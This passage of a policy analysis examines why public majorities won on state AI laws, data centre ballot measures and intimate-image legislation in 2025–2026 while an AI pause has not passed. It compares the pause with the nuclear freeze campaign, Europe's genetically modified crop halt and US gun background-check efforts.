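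The administration has had more success with individual states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

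In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the chamber's majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though it is unclear how much AI contributed to his win. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

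### What the frontier laws left out

California and New York did pass laws on frontier AI. California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report dangers. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version for independent audits from 2030.

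New York's RAISE Act was weakened more than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the deaths of 100 people. That rule was the closest thing in either law to a conditional pause, since a company would have had to hold back a dangerous model until it was safer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of it with rules like California's. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

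In a January 2025 poll that Public Citizen cites, 73% of Americans supported making companies get approval from a government board before releasing advanced models. Neither state requires approval. Voters got laws on the subject they were worried about, but the laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Still, most state AI bills fail. The association counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law.

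### What voters decided about data centres

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), Redbud Consulting's results tracker, showed in a partial count early on 4 November that voters had passed 33 of 45 measures against data centres. Six more were ahead and five places had posted no results, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Only one community had sided with the industry, although news reports after the midterms gave the impression that 12 measures had failed.

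The final count was even more lopsided. Voters chose limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. Redbud's total is higher than Ballotpedia's, probably because the two trackers include slightly different measures.

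Voters approved 27 restrictive measures and defeated 13 that favoured data centres. Of the 27, only five were complete bans, 12 were partial bans, and three were six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that every community except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

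*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that residents' worries were mostly local, as in the August survey of data centre opponents. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people brought up their utility bills almost every time he knocked on a door. Keeping a data centre out of one town also doesn't stop companies from training more powerful models somewhere else.

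Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group quoted in Mother Jones. The group has an interest in exaggerating the gap, but the industry lost almost everywhere, so even a much smaller advantage would show that outspending opponents was not enough to win. Appeals to the race with China did not help either. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" did not resonate "at all in places that it really needed to".

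Some of the communities also gave up investment they could have used. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, made it harder for the city to approve projects like its data centre. The mayor, Ted Neitzke, had said that worry about having no development, and what that would do to the roads and his old high school, kept him awake, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026).

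So far the bans have hardly slowed the industry. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027, about 17 times as much. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), state law often protects projects that already have approval, and owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors.

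Statewide limits have been harder to get. Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. In Ohio, a proposal failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot. Oregon has paused certain permits. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants an immediate moratorium to follow Greg Abbott's disputed halt, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If she imposes one, it will show whether a state with a large share of the industry's planned investment can stop that investment.

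### Intimate images of real people

Congress has passed one popular AI law quickly. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Senate passed the bill without objection in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May. That year, Britain also made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent.

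Cruz sponsored the Take It Down Act a few months before he tried to stop states from regulating AI, so a politician can help the public get its way on one AI question and resist it on another. The act was meant to help sympathetic victims, many of them teenage girls, and it met no serious opposition from business. Meta, Google and TikTok supported it. The act required some of their staff time but did not limit the models anyone could build.

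### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with federal safety standards and a pause. Its entries are considerably simplified, and when a law passed in weakened form, whether the public "won" is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Who bears the cost | Local, visible harm? | Who decides | Stops investment? | Does a rival country matter? | Did the public win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
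| Keeping state AI laws | AI companies facing different rules | Partly, such as harm to children | Congress | No | Yes, according to the losing side | Yes |
| Ban on intimate images | Offenders and websites | Visible, with identifiable victims | Congress and the president | No | No | Yes |
| California and New York frontier laws | The largest developers | No | Legislatures and governors | No | A little | Partly |
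| Utah's frontier bill | The largest developers | Partly, for children | Legislature, under White House pressure | No | A little | No |
| Local data centre limits | Builders, and towns that lose tax revenue | Yes | Mostly local voters | Yes, in one place | Hardly | Yes |
| Maine's data centre pause | Builders, and towns that lose tax revenue | Yes | Legislature and governor | Yes, across the state | Hardly | No |
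| Texas's data centre halt | Builders and landowners | Yes | Governor | Disputed | A little | Partly |
| Binding federal safety standards | The largest developers | Mostly no | Congress and the president | No | Yes, according to opponents | No |
| AI pause | Developers, investors and users | No | Congress and the president | Yes | Yes | No |

The public sometimes gets its way on AI, so the lack of a pause cannot be explained by voters having no influence over AI policy in general. The industry spent money and still lost in the Senate and in most of the towns. Money may still have mattered where fewer people were paying attention. It is easier to lobby a governor over the wording of a bill than to persuade thousands of people that they want a data centre next door, and Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act made it more acceptable to the companies.

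The China argument also failed as a defense of preemption, but it might still work against a pause. A senator who believes in the race with China can think that companies could win it while obeying state laws on deepfakes, but it is harder to believe that they could win it after they had stopped developing AI.

Governments' dependence on investment fits part of the pattern well. The successful state and federal measures let companies keep building, and the local bans mostly moved construction elsewhere. But Hacker and Pierson argued that business has the most power where firms can easily leave, and a company can leave a town more easily than a state or a country. On that reasoning, towns should have been the most reluctant to refuse construction. They weren't, probably because residents could see what a ban would spare them, while the tax revenue would have gone through a budget that few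 people read.

The results also support the view that people care more about AI when they can see the harm. Voters could hear a cooling system or see a higher electricity bill, and members of Congress could meet the victims of fake images, so neither had to believe a forecast to act. The frontier laws in California and New York are an exception because they passed without an AI disaster or an angry electorate, though they were also cut back the most before passing.

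The 99 to 1 Senate vote against preemption is weak evidence that Congress would pass a law just because it was popular, since stopping a proposal is easier than passing one. Suppose a federal bill has to get through a committee, both houses and the president, with a 70% chance at each stage. It would become law only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). This gives opponents a large advantage, which helped the public when the industry wanted preemption but helps the industry when the public wants a pause.

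Voters did pass limits on data centres, 25 of them legally binding. But they could vote on the limits directly, and Mother Jones reports that citizens themselves had put more than half of the measures on the ballot. The United States has no national referendum, so supporters of a pause cannot bypass Congress this way.

### What so few cases cannot prove

A pause differs from a town's data centre ban in almost every column of the table, so several differences could explain why towns can stop data centres but Washington won't stop training runs. With data centres, the harm is visible, voters decide directly, less investment is at stake, and towns are not racing each other. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters, because even five yes-or-no differences can combine in 32 ways and the table has only nine cases, including the pause.

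The 41 local votes were not independent tests. About half were in Ohio, including four in the city of Wilmington, and all took place on a day when voters were turning against Trump's party. Places that welcomed data centres had less reason to hold a vote, so the results show what happens where opponents are organised and may be a much weaker guide to other places.

Maine offers the closest comparison, because the state and its towns considered pauses on the same kind of building in the same year. The governor stopped a statewide pause, and then three towns approved their own. But the statewide pause needed the governor's agreement, would have lasted much longer than six months and would have covered far more land, so it is still impossible to tell which difference mattered.

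A statewide vote in Ohio would distinguish between some of these causes. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and supporters of the proposal that failed to qualify this year may try again. Voters would decide directly, as they did in the towns, but with a whole state's investment at stake. Approval would suggest that Maine's pause failed because it needed a governor's signature, while a rejection would more likely mean that people become more cautious when their own state has more to lose.

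## Whether comparable majorities won in the past

Votes on AI are few and recent, but large majorities have wanted to stop or restrict other technologies. In the early 1980s, most Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals, but they did not get a freeze. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for more than five years. In the United States, more than 80% of adults have long wanted background checks on all gun buyers, but Congress has repeatedly failed to require them.

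### The nuclear freeze

In 1979, the defence analyst Randall Forsberg spoke to American peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. She told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her proposal would have stopped both countries from testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons but left their existing arsenals in place.

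The Nation's *Freeze AI!* argues that AI campaigners should copy the nuclear freeze movement. It reports that polls found 70% or more in favour of a freeze, and that an estimated one million people rallied in New York in June 1982. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that year and nine approved it, though California did so with only about 52%. The measures had no legal force; California's, for example, asked the governor to write to the president.

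Support for a nuclear freeze depended heavily on what the Soviet Union would gain. In a 1982 New York Times/CBS poll, 72% supported a freeze at existing levels, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* reported. The possibility of cheating probably mattered too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that Americans had consistently opposed any agreement that relied on the Soviets to police themselves, and that a yes-or-no ballot hid such conditions. Heritage opposed the freeze, but its argument fits a Gallup poll in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983), which found that most evangelicals approved of President Reagan's nuclear arms policies and would also have backed a freeze under the right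 conditions.

The fall from 72% to 30% suggests how much support an AI pause could lose if pollsters told people that China would gain from it. The AI Policy Institute found that support for a temporary ban fell by as much when it offered voters mandatory standards instead.

Reagan's administration argued that the Soviets were already ahead, so a nuclear freeze would preserve their lead. Reagan also claimed that foreign Communists were manipulating the freeze movement. The FBI and CIA found no evidence of this, but in a late 1982 poll for TIME, 39% of Americans agreed that Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders.

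In August 1982, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one the administration preferred. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, campaigners then ran nearly identical television advertisements against ten Republican members of Congress, including Robert Michel, the House minority leader. Michel was re-elected, but Democrats gained 26 seats, and in May 1983 the new House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

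That resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected a freeze in October. The House's own commitment was also weak. Less than a month after backing the freeze, it voted to let work continue on the MX, a new long-range missile. Congress had held up money for the MX in December 1982, which Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons programme.

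Lack of public interest does not explain the failure. In December 1983, 24% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July. More people named it than any other problem. About 100 million people had just watched *The Day After*, an ABC film about a nuclear attack. In the first seven months of 2026, hardly anyone told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem.

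Eleven months after that poll, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. In a January 1985 Los Angeles Times poll (1985), a large majority still wanted a freeze, but slightly more, over 80%, wanted both countries to reduce their arsenals, as Reagan proposed. People who worried about nuclear war could therefore vote for him and still expect arms control.

The campaign's organisers had expected the government's response to be "primarily dependent on the extent of public support", according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. The government refused even though they won that support.

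### What the freeze campaign achieved

Historians disagree about how much the campaign influenced later arms control. At an event described by the Wilson Center, Lawrence Wittner argued that public opposition made Reagan's advisers see his pro-nuclear rhetoric as a liability. He said protest also persuaded them to drop plans to put the neutron bomb in Europe and to favour eliminating all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. A former State Department historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly agreed but disputed important points.

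Henry Maar, who wrote a history of the nuclear freeze movement, gives Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev some of the credit but thinks public pressure made the peace of the late 1980s possible. According to The Nation, the two countries eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%, which went far beyond a freeze. By contrast, an activist recalled in ZNetwork that George Bush credited Reagan's military build-up with ending the Cold War and said "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged it.

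The order of events makes it hard to give the American campaign most of the credit. Reagan committed to arms talks in May 1981, partly because of political pressure in West Germany and other allied countries, according to History News Network. He proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles that November, before the American movement peaked. The treaty eliminating them came in 1987, two years after Gorbachev took power and well after the freeze movement had faded. Protest probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but he also needed a Soviet leader who would agree.

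Reagan also weakened the movement by adopting the goal of disarmament, according to the Foreign Policy Association. A president facing demands for an AI pause could weaken them in the same way by promising to make AI safe.

### The campaign to freeze AI

In the week of 30 November 2026, the group Irreplaceable launched a campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, believes a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, according to WPXI. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, answers by quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

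Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for binding federal rules by January 2030, after a push in the first hundred days of a new president and Congress. By then Trump could no longer veto them. The group has also tried to bypass Congress. In November its education fund and three other organisations asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that they accuse the companies of causing a public nuisance. A judge could order a halt without the support of 60 senators, though an order stopping most of an industry would be extraordinary.

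The lawsuit seeks a halt in the United States whatever China does, so it lacks the mutuality that Forsberg thought would win over the public. A mutual AI freeze might suit American politicians better than the nuclear one did. Reagan could say that a nuclear freeze would preserve a Soviet lead, but by most estimates an AI freeze would preserve an American one, which would give China more reason to refuse it.

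The nuclear freeze also had broader support. Its backers included Catholic bishops, retired admirals and conservatives who wanted a balanced budget, and its main Senate sponsors came from both parties. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 mostly progressive partners for a protest in October 2026, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The nuclear freeze lost much of its bipartisan appeal once every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed it. Randy Kehler, who had put the first freeze measure on a ballot, later regretted working with politicians who mainly wanted to show their opposition to Reagan.

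Irreplaceable wants to unite people angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* casts doubt on whether such a coalition would hold. Some critics of AI dismiss warnings of extinction as industry hype, while some safety campaigners think complaints about data centres' water use are greatly exaggerated. People who stop a data centre in their own town may also lose interest in what happens elsewhere. Forsberg's supporters disagreed about much else but could all ask for the same halt.

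### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for farming or food. Governments created this pause without a law ordering it, by withholding the approval that companies already needed under European law to sell such a crop.

Approving a modified crop in the Union's Council of ministers required 62 of 87 votes, so 26 votes could block it. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, declared that they would hold up new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing modified crops. The European Commission, the Union's executive, could legally have approved a crop when ministers failed to decide, but it largely stopped moving applications forward.

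Food scares had made it politically risky to approve genetically modified food. In March 1996, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying beef was safe. American shipments of modified soya reached Europe that autumn. In 1999, Belgium found toxic dioxins in chickens and eggs. None of these scares involved genetic modification, but they made shoppers distrust officials who called food safe. In a 2001 Eurobarometer survey, about 71% of people in the European Union said they did not want genetically modified food. If AI follows the same pattern, the crisis that leads to a pause may come from another technology.

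Retailers then gave governments a reason to wait. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, removed genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998. The next year Sainsbury's, Carrefour and other chains agreed to work together to find unmodified supplies. They could buy ordinary soya, and shoppers hardly noticed a difference, because the modified crops' benefits went mostly to farmers and seed companies. Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins argued in *Technological Revolution Meets Policy and the Market* (2003) that campaigners in Europe gained influence partly because consumer pressure divided food retailers from the biotechnology industry.

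Few European farmers had anything to lose from restrictions on genetically modified crops. Spain planted about 20,000 hectares of genetically modified maize in 1998, while American farmers planted about 20 million hectares of modified crops. Europe had large biotechnology companies, such as AgrEvo and Zeneca, but governments did not depend on them for growth.

The halt ended roughly as its supporters had promised, after the EU adopted labelling and tracing rules in 2003. The Commission approved a type of sweetcorn in May 2004, although ministers still could not agree on it. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. A pause can end when its stated condition is met, but Europeans have grown very few genetically modified crops since, so the industry had good reason to fear lasting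 effects.

A European halt like the one on modified crops would do much less to reduce the danger from AI. Keeping modified crops out of European farms and food gave Europeans what they wanted, even though American farmers more than doubled their planting of these crops between 1998 and 2004. But if an American or Chinese company lost control of a powerful model, a European ban on selling it would offer little protection. An AI pause would also have to stop research, which the crop halt allowed to continue.

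### Background checks for gun buyers

Federal law makes licensed gun dealers check whether buyers have criminal records or are otherwise barred from owning guns. In most states, an unlicensed private seller can sell to a stranger without a check. In January 2013, Pew Research Center found that 85% of Americans wanted checks on private sales and 12% did not.

A month earlier, a gunman had killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In April, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for an amendment to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online, but the amendment needed 60 votes. Four Republicans supported it. Four Democrats from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, all states with many gun owners, opposed it.

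When 85% of people support checks and 12% oppose them, a politician gains votes by opposing checks only if opponents are about seven times as likely as supporters to change their vote over the issue. The gun lobby was strong because many of its supporters acted on the issue. Pew found that 23% of people who put gun rights first had given money to a group involved in gun policy, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first. The defeat also upset fewer people than the level of support for checks suggested. After the Senate vote, only 47% of Americans told Pew they were angry or disappointed, while 39% were relieved or happy.

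Support also shrank when people voted directly. Washington State approved wider background checks for gun sales in 2014 with 59% of the vote. Two years later, Nevada approved them with just over 50%, and Maine rejected them by 52% to 48%, even though supporters had outspent opponents in both states. Some voters who liked the idea may have disliked the specific measure, and the same could happen with a proposal to pause AI.

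The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on them. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Congress passed a narrower law within a month, with votes from 15 Republican senators. The law strengthened checks on buyers under 21 and clarified which sellers needed a licence, but left many private sales unchecked.

AI has no obvious equivalent to these gun owners. On the Data for Progress figures, opponents of a pause would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as supporters to base their vote on it, a smaller ratio than gun owners needed. But there is little sign of a mass movement to punish politicians for slowing AI, and the voters who have punished them so far mostly opposed data centres. A pause would also let people keep their current chatbots. Investors might be the nearest equivalent, especially if a pause lowered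 the value of people's retirement savings.

### What decided the outcome

The table shows some of the main differences between these cases and an AI pause. The cases were chosen for their different outcomes, so they can suggest why popular policies succeed or fail, but not how often.

| Case | If politicians do nothing | Main opposition | Does it depend on a rival country? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
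| Nuclear freeze | Both countries keep building weapons | The Reagan administration | Yes | No freeze, and a disputed influence on later reductions |
| Genetically modified crops | New crops stay off the market | Seed companies and exporting countries | No | A halt of more than five years |
| Gun background checks | Private sales continue without checks | Gun owners who vote on the issue | No | Failure in 2013, and a narrower law in 2022 |
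| AI pause | Companies keep training models | Trump, developers and investors | Yes, according to the race argument | No pause by early December 2026 |

Fear of a foreign rival helped defeat the nuclear freeze, but background checks for gun buyers failed without any such fear. An agreement with China would therefore remove one obstacle to an AI pause, but Congress might still not pass the pause. The freeze also shows that public attention is not enough when the president opposes a measure and can offer voters another way to reduce the danger.

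Delay gave European opponents of modified crops what they wanted. Five governments could stop new crops by withholding approval, whereas American supporters of a freeze or of background checks had to win every vote. The veto points that protect AI companies from a pause would work against them if they needed permission to train each new model.

A licensing law could make a later pause much easier, even if its supporters only wanted better safety tests. Regulators could halt development by refusing licences, or by failing to agree on what a company had to prove. Trump has ruled out licensing and New York dropped its nearest equivalent, so companies can keep developing AI unless a government stops them.

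The European Union depends heavily on foreign AI developers, as it did on foreign crop developers during the crop halt, but a few national governments can't keep new models out just by withholding their votes. The AI Act does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, though the Commission can order a company to withdraw one that poses serious risks.
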